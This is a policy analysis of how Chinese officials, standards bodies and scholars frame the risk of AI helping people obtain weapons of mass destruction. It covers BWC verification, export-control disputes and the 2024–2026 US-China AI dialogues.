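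Guo's choice of risk classes is also slightly awkward. He referred to the Framework but left out application risks, the class where Framework 1.0 put weapons misuse. He was probably using a familiar phrase loosely.

Spokespeople often avoid questions, so one reply is weak evidence. The ministry may have preferred not to comment on a danger that American companies were publicising while some of them were also calling for limits on China's access to AI. It could have strengthened the case for those limits by calling the risk serious, and would have looked complacent if it had called the risk small. But the reporter asked the question after the press conference, which normally gives officials time to prepare an answer, so the omission was more likely a choice than an oversight.

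Censorship doesn't explain it, because both Chinese outlets put biological weapons in their headlines, followed by "外交部回应" ("foreign ministry responds"). Chinese readers could compare the reporter's question with the ministry's response.

### Support for inspections under the BWC

China's position on biological weapons is much older than its position on AI and concerns the conduct of states. The BWC has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. China has since repeatedly called for members to resume negotiations on a legally binding protocol that includes verification.

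China risks little by taking this position while American opposition makes a protocol unlikely. China was itself wary of intrusive inspections during the original talks, so it might attach more conditions to its support if a new draft appeared. But the position is serious and has wide support among developing countries, and it lets Chinese diplomats present the United States as the main obstacle to a stronger treaty.

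When Chinese diplomats discuss biological weapons, they mainly propose verification as the remedy. This pushes misuse of AI by individuals into the background, because inspectors visit declared laboratories to check whether a government is cheating and would never see a conversation with a model on someone's home computer. Inspections could help with a large state or private facility that used AI to speed up forbidden work, but even there inspectors would examine fermenters, records and staff, which show the work itself and rarely the advice behind it.

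Some Chinese scholars have begun to discuss AI and biological weapons together. In an essay summarised by Concordia AI, Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned that models with their safeguards trained away could make it easier to reconstruct dangerous organisms, and so raise the risk of bioterrorism. She counts the lack of a verification mechanism in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the lack of any binding treaty on AI among the weaknesses in how governments would respond. She also complains that great-power rivalry shuts developing countries out of important biological databases.

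The American position has shifted, too. In the second half of 2025, President Trump and Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, each spoke in support of using AI to verify compliance with the BWC. Concordia AI sees possible common ground with China's preference for working through the UN. There may be some, but China wants a negotiated treaty with legal duties, while the American statements were about using a technology to detect violations. An agreement on that use would not address the risk of AI helping people who want a weapon.

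### Objections to export controls

The second of the older positions concerns trade. Each of the main weapons treaties combines its ban with a promise that members may share the technology for peaceful purposes. Under Article X of the BWC, for example, members agree to exchange equipment, materials and information as fully as possible for peaceful uses of biology. Developing countries have long argued that richer ones neglect this promise to share, even though they observe the ban.

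China objects in particular to informal groups of supplier countries that write export control lists among themselves. One is the Australia Group, whose roughly 40 members coordinate their controls on exports of chemical and biological items. China is not a member. In its view, such groups use non-proliferation as a pretext to deny developing countries equipment that they need for medicine, farming and industry.

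In 2021 China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly in a resolution titled "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". It urges states to promote trade in peaceful technology without affecting their non-proliferation duties, and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Assembly adopted it that December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The United States, the members of the European Union and Japan were among those that voted against it.

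China won the vote, but with only 78 of the UN's 193 members in favour. Many developing countries abstained or did not vote. Opponents said that the treaties' meetings already deal with peaceful uses, and that the resolution would weaken export controls that stop weapons programmes. The Assembly passed a follow-up resolution in 2022, again on a divided vote.

Both sides have a point. A fermenter or a DNA synthesiser is useful for both vaccines and weapons, and refusing to sell one to a poor country's laboratory does real harm. But suppliers can't judge a buyer's intentions from the equipment, so they use lists and licences.

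China accepts export controls in principle but disputes who should decide them. It has its own control list for dual-use items, and in 2016 it proposed to BWC members an export control regime for biology. This position is coherent, but the commerce ministry's October 2026 proposal to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies makes it harder to defend, because China drew up the list of technologies by itself.

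This history bears on AI because Chinese diplomats would invite controls on who may buy the technology if they described its misuse for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons as proliferation. The United States already restricts China's purchases of advanced AI chips, and it tightened those rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. By blaming terrorists and criminals instead, China can ask for cooperation without accepting that any government may withhold AI from another.

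The Global AI Governance Initiative fits this reading. It has a sentence on terrorists, but China also uses it to oppose technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. However, no Chinese official is known to have explained the choice of words this way, and terrorism is a natural first example for any government. Chinese drafters also don't avoid the word "proliferation" altogether, since the white paper mentions "proliferation risks".

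### Talks with the United States

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House (2024) described them as an exchange of views on AI risk and safety. The Chinese delegation included the CAC, the regulator behind TC260's frameworks, the first of which TC260 published four months later. The American side complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither side announced anything on WMD.

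That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is still the two governments' firmest agreement on AI and any weapon of mass destruction. It covers the two states' command over weapons they already have and does not address people who might use AI to get one.

Misuse of AI by non-state actors came up in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. According to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI, especially "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". China's account was less specific. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said only that the two presidents had had constructive exchanges and agreed to hold a dialogue between governments.

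Bessent's aim would be difficult for China to accept if taken literally. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so non-state actors can already download them. An agreement to prevent that would have to restrict open release, which China has so far allowed. Bessent may have meant only the most capable models, or only models that are good at cyberattacks. He did not name any weapon, and his remark is an American official's description of a plan. The Chinese side did not repeat that description.

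Chinese experts spoke more openly than their government. According to Concordia AI, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote just before the visit that one of the most pressing AI risks was non-state actors gaining the ability to carry out cyber and biological attacks.

### What the September summit produced

American and Chinese teams discussed AI again shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, so Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead on trade, also handled AI. They may be the quickest route to the two presidents, but neither is an arms control official.

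The official results on AI were short, and both sides gave them in almost the same words. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Yonhap, the two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The fact sheet calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two results but calls it AI.

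Neither statement mentions terrorists, non-state actors or the biological, chemical or nuclear misuse of AI. The White House said the leaders agreed at the summit that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, but that is a traditional proliferation concern about a state and doesn't involve AI.

Later Chinese comments added little on weapons. According to 直新闻's account of the 28 September press conference (2026), Guo described the dialogue as a way to promote AI that is "向善普惠" ("for good and for everyone"). *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary by the state news site 中国经济网, lists false information, privacy leaks, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse as risks the dialogue might address. It says the two countries could use the dialogue to prevent malicious misuse but, like the diplomats, doesn't say what that misuse would consist of. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls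 for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for China and the United States to discuss globally applicable rules and to keep AI under human control, again without naming a weapon.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In 新华网's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the official Chinese readout, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and "确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下" ("ensure that AI is always under human control"). He also praises joint work against drugs, illegal migration and telecom fraud, a list that does not include non-proliferation.

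Bessent again gave a fuller version, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout includes the general principle but doesn't mention military operations. As in May, the more specific commitment comes from an American official on television, so it would be unwise to count it as a Chinese promise until Beijing puts it in writing.

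Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in China that day. *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (Scripps News, 2026) reports agreements on energy and nuclear risks. Whether the nuclear part covers AI is unconfirmed.

| Date | American account | Chinese account | AI help with WMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Views exchanged on AI risk and safety | Views exchanged; objection to American restrictions | Not mentioned |
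| November 2024, leaders' meeting | Humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons | The same | Not mentioned; concerns command of existing weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | Keep models from non-state actors (Bessent) | Agreement to hold a dialogue | No weapon mentioned |
| September 2026, Washington | Dialogue and incident channel | The same | Not mentioned |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) | Guard against AI safety risks; human control | Not mentioned |

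Readouts are short and omit much of what officials discuss, so the two sides may have talked about biological misuse in private. The dialogue's remit of "risks and benefits" is wide enough to include it. But neither government announced a joint commitment on the subject, which suggests they made none. Such a commitment would have been an easy success to announce, particularly since both governments say they want to keep these weapons from terrorists.

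The incident channel is the result that could matter most for weapons misuse, depending on what counts as an incident. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that the United States proposed that each side notify the other when an AI incident becomes a matter of national security. By several accounts, the channel so far is an open line between Bessent and He. Nobody has published a definition of an incident. If police in one country caught a group using the other country's model to plan an attack with a pathogen, a call would clearly make sense. It is much less clear that China would report a laboratory test in which a newly released Chinese model gave real help with a dangerous virus, although that warning would come earlier and be more useful.

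Yang argues that people are wrong to compare the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline suited nuclear arsenals, which a few states keep in known places under a chain of command. AI models spread far more widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. The objection is a good one for weapons misuse, because a person who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards causes no event that either government would notice. Neither would have anything to report until that person acted in the physical world.

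On the day the summit's main talks opened, NTI's Nathan Paxton urged both presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons. He worries less about terrorists than about how the two governments see each other. He argues that if China believes it is being locked out of a potentially decisive technology, it may also assume the worst about American intentions in biology, and American reassurances may not help. Each side's defensive research would then look threatening to the other. His argument is speculative, and he offers no evidence that either government has changed its biological plans because of AI. But it gives the dialogue a purpose that the official texts leave out, because the two governments could explain to each other what they are testing and why, which would leave them less reason to guess.

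## Terrorism, proliferation or state programmes

When Chinese drafters name someone who might misuse AI, they usually name terrorists, extremists or criminals. But several of the measures they propose come from export control, which governments use mainly against foreign weapons programmes. The drafters may have been thinking of terrorism, proliferation, or both as a single problem, as in Resolution 1540. The distinction matters to a Chinese developer because it determines whether a foreign government's laboratory counts as a misuser or a customer. None of the AI texts deals with weapons work by the Chinese state itself, though American officials have reported concerns about such work since 1993.

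### Terrorists as the main fear

The best evidence that China mainly fears terrorists is a change of wording. In 2025 TC260 wrote about extremists and terrorists instead of the non-experts it had written about in 2024, but it kept the same four weapons, so the drafters probably thought about whom to name. Chinese diplomats also name terrorists and criminals, and the police would enforce much of the law that applies to a user inside China.

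The phrase 极端势力 ("extreme forces") in the Global AI Governance Initiative comes from older security language. Since 2001, China and its partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, have treated terrorism, separatism and extremism as one group of threats. Officials can add the phrase out of habit, without having considered nerve agents or pathogens.

The public record of terrorists using AI doesn't settle the matter either. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, describes their use of language models as 零散、实验性 ("scattered and experimental") in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, the university's March 2026 report on misuse by non-state actors. His cases include a video with an AI-generated newsreader that Islamic State supporters circulated after the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, and a young man who confided in a chatbot for weeks before trying to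 kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021. None of his cases involves a weapon of mass destruction. A drafter concerned about terrorists with a pathogen is therefore relying on forecasts, though a government can reasonably prepare for a danger before the first case.

A motive requirement would confirm that terrorism is the main concern. A duty could cover only help given "for terrorist purposes", or companies could be told to check users against lists of terrorist organisations. The remedies would then be mostly domestic, and the rules would treat a foreign defence ministry that bought access to a model as an ordinary customer.

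### Missiles and end-use checks

The inclusion of missiles in TC260's list makes more sense if the concern is foreign weapons programmes rather than terrorism. Some armed groups fire missiles, often because a government supplied them, but an extremist with a chatbot is much more likely to try a poison. The list also matches China's old export rules. The measure on tracing end use also suggests a concern with foreign programmes, because it works better for known companies and institutes than for people who hide who they are.

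Chinese officials have dealt with accusations of proliferation for decades, as the United States has long accused Chinese companies of supplying weapons programmes. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that in 2021 the United States sanctioned three entities in China over goods and technology for Iran, North Korea and Syria that could help with nuclear-capable missiles. A Congressional Research Service report of May 2026, described in The Washington Times (2026), found that the Chinese government had stopped its direct involvement in nuclear-related proliferation and its transfers of complete missile systems. Chinese companies were still selling related goods, though, and American officials still considered China's export controls weak.

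That history makes a concern about proliferation plausible. It also makes it easier to believe that TC260 adopted a familiar official list that included missiles, without considering whether a chatbot could help anyone build a missile.

A rule covering foreign government buyers would be the clearest sign that the drafters had proliferation in mind. It might put model weights on a control list, or require suppliers to check every recipient, private or official. TC260's clause on supplying models abroad is not such a rule, because it only repeats existing export law.

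### Both at once

TC260's 2025 passage combines concerns about terrorism and proliferation, as Resolution 1540 does. It describes terrorists gaining weapons knowledge and harm to existing control regimes. In October 2026, the commerce ministry similarly justified an export ban by citing "non-state actors or malicious entities".

This combined reading fits the wording best because it explains why terrorists and missiles appear in the same passage. Under the other readings, either the terrorists or the missiles must be a leftover from some older text. But the combination may be partly an accident. TC260 is not known to have cited Resolution 1540 or explained its choice, and a drafter who pasted together stock phrases from the police and the commerce ministry would have produced much the same result.

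The table shows how future wording could tell the readings apart, and which misusers each would cover.

| | Terrorism | Proliferation | Both, as in Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that would show it | A duty limited to help "for terrorist purposes" | Model weights on a control list; checks on every recipient, governments included | "Non-state actors" with no mention of motive, and a duty on the state to legislate |
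| Main remedies | Filters, refusals, reports to the police | Licences, end-use checks, treaties | Domestic law and export controls aimed at private holders |
| Extremist with a chatbot | Covered | Covered, though licences do little at home | Covered |
| Broker who sells for profit | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Foreign state laboratory | Not covered | Covered | Only through export controls |
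| China's own military laboratories | Not covered | Covered in principle, by the BWC | Not covered |

### Six experts on non-state misuse

The Tsinghua report is the fullest Chinese expert statement on the subject. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published it as a set of six signed essays. In February 2026 the centre had discussed AI and international security in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss-based mediation organisation. Misuse by non-state actors was one of the main topics. Two of the six essays first appeared on Brookings' website.

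The essays are expert opinion, not state policy. CISS does commissioned research for the foreign ministry and other ministries, so officials may well know the arguments. But the essays contradict one another on important points, which would be unlikely in a government paper. Their writers also chose a subject that American experts were already willing to discuss, so the report is weak evidence of how China ranks this danger against others.

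Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argues that the main danger is that AI reduces the expertise needed to make these weapons, which the *International AI Safety Report* also describes, rather than that it creates a new kind of weapon. She adds that a model can help with planning but can't carry out a chemical synthesis or check that it worked. She considers such misuse unlikely but extremely serious if it happens, and says evidence of real cases is still at an early stage.

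She relies on foreign evidence, citing OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, the *International AI Safety Report*, and Brent and McKelvey's study of three American models from 2024. She doesn't use the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results for Chinese models, which had been public for months. Those results would have suited her argument better, since anyone can download most of the Chinese models tested.

Xiao also writes that the risk doesn't depend entirely on a person's intentions, because it comes from the spread of the capability itself. Non-proliferation specialists reason the same way, though she applies the idea to individuals and criminal groups. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University warns that AI could bring about 军备扩散 ("arms proliferation") in nuclear weapons and missiles, but for biology he writes of 生物恐怖主义或生物犯罪 ("bioterrorism or biological crime"). If TC260's drafters think as Lu does, their single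 passage may cover two separate fears, proliferation for nuclear weapons and missiles, and terrorism or crime for biological weapons.

The experts don't all define "non-state actor" the same way. Li Qiang, a legal scholar (not the premier), includes companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as terrorists and armed groups. He then writes that non-state actors can hardly ever use advanced AI responsibly. Taken literally, that would include Alibaba, which he later cites as a good example of managing risk. Resolution 1540 avoids this problem by covering only those who act without a state's lawful authority. Without a similar limit, a Chinese rule could restrict the laboratories that build and test the safeguards.

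Xiao argues that developers should decide what to release based on a model's capabilities, rather than choosing between open and closed models. A developer might publish a model that is good at general reasoning or programming, but should restrict one that has shown abilities relevant to CBRN weapons or skill at deception. Before publishing any weights, companies should test how non-experts might misuse the model and bring in outside specialists, for example in biosecurity. They could then widen access in stages, starting with researchers, and withhold the weights until safety research has caught up.

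The test with non-experts is more specific than anything TC260 asks for and would come close to measuring uplift, but Xiao doesn't say how strong an ability must be before the restriction applies. If the last stage is always publication, staged release only gains time. A developer could use that time to repair flaws or warn DNA suppliers, but would also need to be willing to stop before the last stage. Two of her other suggestions are weaker, because licence terms that forbid dangerous uses won't stop someone planning a mass murder, and checks by cloud companies affect only people who need to rent computing power.

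Sun, whose essay is about terrorists, proposes adding highly capable models and key equipment to multilateral export controls. He also wants cloud companies to check who is training large models, and suggests borrowing from an American scheme that approves trusted foreign buyers in advance. Support for export controls is surprising from a Chinese scholar, since the United States uses its own against China, though China would presumably have a say in the rules of a multilateral system. Sun concedes that the current controls mostly serve technological competition, but thinks they still keep some unidentified users away from strong models.

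Qi Haotian of Peking University is much less keen on restricting access. He would first strengthen institutions, technical safeguards and coordination between regulators, because broad limits on the spread of AI could hold back poorer countries. He thinks the worst dangers arise when several factors combine, so that a biological design tool becomes highly dangerous only where laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online.

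Qi's argument implies that governments should put more effort into overseeing laboratories and suppliers than into restricting models. That is sensible as long as practical skill remains a real obstacle, but the evidence on this is out of date for current models. The argument also doesn't justify leaving models unrestricted, because a government can't be sure it has closed every poorly run laboratory or blocked every way of getting materials.

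The essays are the best expert support for the combined reading. Sun's begins with terrorists and ends with export controls. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, calls for a UN-based framework for AI 防扩散 ("non-proliferation") that would work alongside the UN's counter-terrorism programme. But the report came out after TC260's first two editions, so it can't show what their drafters intended.

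### Should China treat AI like nuclear technology?

Zheng takes his idea of non-proliferation from the history of the NPT, which binds states but has also helped to keep nuclear weapons from private groups. He gives three reasons for this:

- governments strictly control the materials and technology;
- each state is responsible for the institutes, companies and individuals on its territory;
- the nuclear powers agree that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable.

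He doubts that this system could work for AI, because AI is widely sold and easy to obtain. Inspectors cannot control it by counting items or guarding a stock of material. He therefore wants an AI version of non-proliferation to concentrate on the most dangerous uses and leave the rest of the technology alone.

Other Chinese scholars want to drop the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Overcoming the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University respond to Western and UN proposals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for limits on the spread of frontier AI, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison have looked to nuclear arms control for lessons, and the UN Secretary-General has suggested an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su and Jia argue that these proposals rest on two mistakes.

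Su and Jia call one error the 颠覆性技术误区 ("disruptive technology error"). They argue that AI and nuclear technology are alike mainly in being exceptional for their time, which doesn't explain much about how either works. A nuclear weapon needs scarce material and large facilities that outsiders can watch, while AI develops through open research and becomes valuable by spreading into many fields. They also argue that nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not where it is, whereas AI regulators and developers are equally ignorant of both.

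The 冷战误区 ("Cold War error") is to treat China and the United States like the Soviet Union and the United States. The Cold War blocs hardly traded with each other, whereas China and the United States depend on each other economically, and other countries and companies now have more influence. Talk of an NPT for AI could backfire, because countries that are behind may fear that the rules will keep them behind permanently, and rush to catch up before anyone adopts them.

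Su and Jia attribute the January 2025 US export control framework to Cold War thinking, and take the success of DeepSeek's open models as evidence that such a blockade doesn't work. Sun cites the same framework in arguing for controls on strong models. Chinese experts evidently disagree on whether governments should restrict access to advanced AI.

The argument against the analogy is convincing for AI as a whole but weaker for help with these weapons. When Su and Jia describe the dangers of AI spreading, they mention false news and the manipulation of public opinion, and otherwise concentrate on military uses. The ignorance they describe is much smaller in biology. Specialists know fairly well which pathogens and kinds of knowledge are dangerous, or they couldn't have written the question sets that testers use. But regulators don't know how much a particular model helps or who is using it,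 which is close to the problem nuclear regulators face.

The analogy also holds better for materials than for models, because a weapon still needs fissile material, chemical ingredients or DNA. A government could accept all of Su and Jia's points about models and still put strict controls on DNA suppliers.

Su and Jia suggest other comparisons, including the internet, electricity and food safety. Food safety is perhaps the most useful for a regulator, because it involves testing before sale and different rules for different products. But the comparison fails when it comes to recalls, at least for open-weight models.

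Su and Jia point out that the choice of comparison has political consequences, and they accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War analogy to build support for a hard line on China. Comparing AI to electricity also suits China, because hardly anyone thinks one country should deny electricity to another. The electricity comparison may still be sound, but its political convenience is a reason to judge it separately for each danger.

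### American findings on Chinese biological research

*Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, notes that governments drafted the biological weapons treaties to restrain state-run programmes, which grew pathogens in secure facilities. China's AI texts, by contrast, mostly describe misuse by private actors.

The main public allegations about China's own work come from an annual American report on compliance with arms control agreements. The latest edition seems to be the one that the U.S. State Department (2025) published in April 2025, covering events in 2024. It makes three kinds of statement about China:

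- **The past.** The department assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and reportedly turned six pathogens and toxins into weapons. China joined the BWC in 1984, so the last years of such a programme would have broken the treaty. The department says it lacks the information to decide whether China ever eliminated the programme, as the treaty requires.
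- **Current research.** Chinese military medical institutions carried out research on toxins and biotechnology in 2024 that could have weapons applications. China's yearly declarations to other BWC members don't mention its research on marine toxins.
- **AI.** China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons.

The statement on AI is very weak. Almost any country with competent biologists could probably do the same. The department doesn't say that China has used AI in this way, name a tool, or estimate how much difference it would make. News coverage made the claim stronger. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that China's military "is using" AI as part of the research.

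The department discloses little evidence for the rest of its finding. It locates the old production sites in Beijing and Lingbao, but for the current work it names no institute, experiment or quantity, and says only that more information may be available in classified form. The secrecy may protect real intelligence sources, but it prevents outsiders from checking the finding. They cannot, for example, distinguish a military hospital that studies marine toxins to treat divers from a weapons designer who studies the same toxins.

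The wording is also inconsistent. The department's formal finding is that China "previously engaged" in worrying activities, but the analysis beneath it describes research in 2024. The department also dates China's signature of the BWC to 1972, twelve years before China joined. This is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the main allegation.

The State Department says that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the treaty, but it reports only concerns about China. Marine toxins first appeared among those concerns in the 2024 edition of its compliance report, according to The Washington Times (2024). In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists accused the 2020 edition of offering little evidence, although it focused on nuclear and other treaties.

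Some American analysts see use by the Chinese state as a bigger danger than private misuse. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) describes two ways Chinese AI could threaten the United States: direct use by the Communist Party and the worldwide spread of open-weight models. It argues that the most serious risks come from China's political system. The report's summary lists biological weapons development as a concern but gives no test result to support this, though it does for its claims about cyberattacks. CNAS has still worked with Chinese scientists on private misuse, helping to organise the unofficial dialogue behind the recommendations on AI and biology that Tianjin University endorsed.

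### China's replies

China says it supports completely banning and destroying all weapons of mass destruction, and the Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) repeats this position. China has never acknowledged an offensive biological programme in its declarations to the convention's members.

Chinese spokespeople usually reject the American reports as a whole. In 2020 Zhao Lijian accused the United States of "fabricating" issues and of acting like "a judge or referee", according to The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World's Deadliest Weapons*. In February 2026 Mao Ning called a separate American accusation about nuclear tests "entirely groundless" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*). China doesn't seem to have published a reply to the 2025 finding on biology or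 to the sentence about AI.

Chinese officials have also demanded that the United States explain what they call its "bio-military activities", especially at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, and at US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The United States says that the Ukrainian laboratories do public health work. Chinese officials also say that US opposition to a verification protocol has prevented the inspections that could settle such questions.

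The reply's strongest point is about verification, because inspectors could in principle visit laboratories in both countries. The charges about Ukraine are much weaker, since neither China nor Russia has produced public evidence of weapons work there. The reply also doesn't answer the specific American questions. China could say what happened at Beijing and Lingbao, or add its marine toxin research to its yearly declaration, without waiting for a new treaty.

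China has also missed chances to discuss American concerns in private. In 2020, Chinese officials failed to appear at an online meeting about them, citing technical problems (The Washington Times, 2021). It was their first refusal in four years, and they declined again the following year (The Washington Times, 2022). Both accounts rely on the State Department's version of events, and relations were unusually bad during the pandemic. Still, if China had wanted to clear up a misunderstanding, it would have had good reason to reschedule.

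### Does the focus on private misuse help or hide?

Chinese and American experts have concentrated on non-state actors, which has let them agree on details that their governments avoid. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), published by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), came out of unofficial talks between specialists from the two countries. The two organisations call for technical guardrails on AI used in biology and for joint work on assessing new risks. They also want governments to make DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers, which Chinese law doesn't clearly require. They propose frameworks to prevent "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which they say nobody should ever create.

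The two organisations present misuse by non-state actors as the shared priority and don't mention state programmes, the BWC or verification. If they had included those subjects, they would have had to discuss Lingbao and Fort Detrick, and there might have been no statement. Zheng writes that cooperation against non-state actors aims to limit the most dangerous uses of AI without limiting the other side's ability to develop it. Xiao thinks such cooperation could help build trust between governments.

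Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, doubts that informal agreement of this kind can lead to a treaty. He calls the idea of an international agreement on the subject "disconnected from reality". The 2026 summits produced no commitment on biology, which supports his pessimism about formal agreements but doesn't show that smaller steps, such as screening rules that each country adopts under its own law, are equally unrealistic.

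The same focus lets both governments avoid scrutiny. A company's safeguards against private misuse do little to stop the state that hosts it. Paxton, the NTI specialist who wrote about the September summit, says that when Anthropic tries to judge whether biological research on its models is suspicious, it considers the pathogen, the user's country, the institution's credibility, and whether the user is hiding an identity or location. A Chinese company using similar criteria would probably regard a Chinese military medical institute as a credible customer. The institute could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company would see its work.

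Paxton adds that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intentions. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so it isn't obvious why a state would want them. Its reasons may be prestige, rivalry between government departments or fear of an enemy. Evidence about AI tools therefore can't settle the American or the Chinese allegations on its own.

The evidence does not establish that China chose the language of terrorism to protect a weapons programme. TC260 is a technical committee that writes for companies, and it would be strange for it to give them duties concerning the army. American officials also talk about non-state actors when they discuss AI with China, as Bessent did in May 2026, and the United States benefits as much as China from leaving military laboratories out. A signed statement and an author who gives the reason are direct evidence that the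 focus on terrorism makes cooperation easier. The evidence that China uses this focus to avoid scrutiny is circumstantial, since it rests on the missed meetings and incomplete declarations, which have nothing to do with AI.

China and the United States could test each other's intentions without accepting inspections or sharing models. The bans in the BWC and China's Biosecurity Law already cover agents designed with AI. The two governments could jointly say so and state explicitly that the ban applies to their own armed forces, much as they agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions on nuclear weapons. The statement wouldn't prove that either was keeping the treaty, but if one refused to make it, the refusal would be hard to attribute to a technical committee's choice of words.
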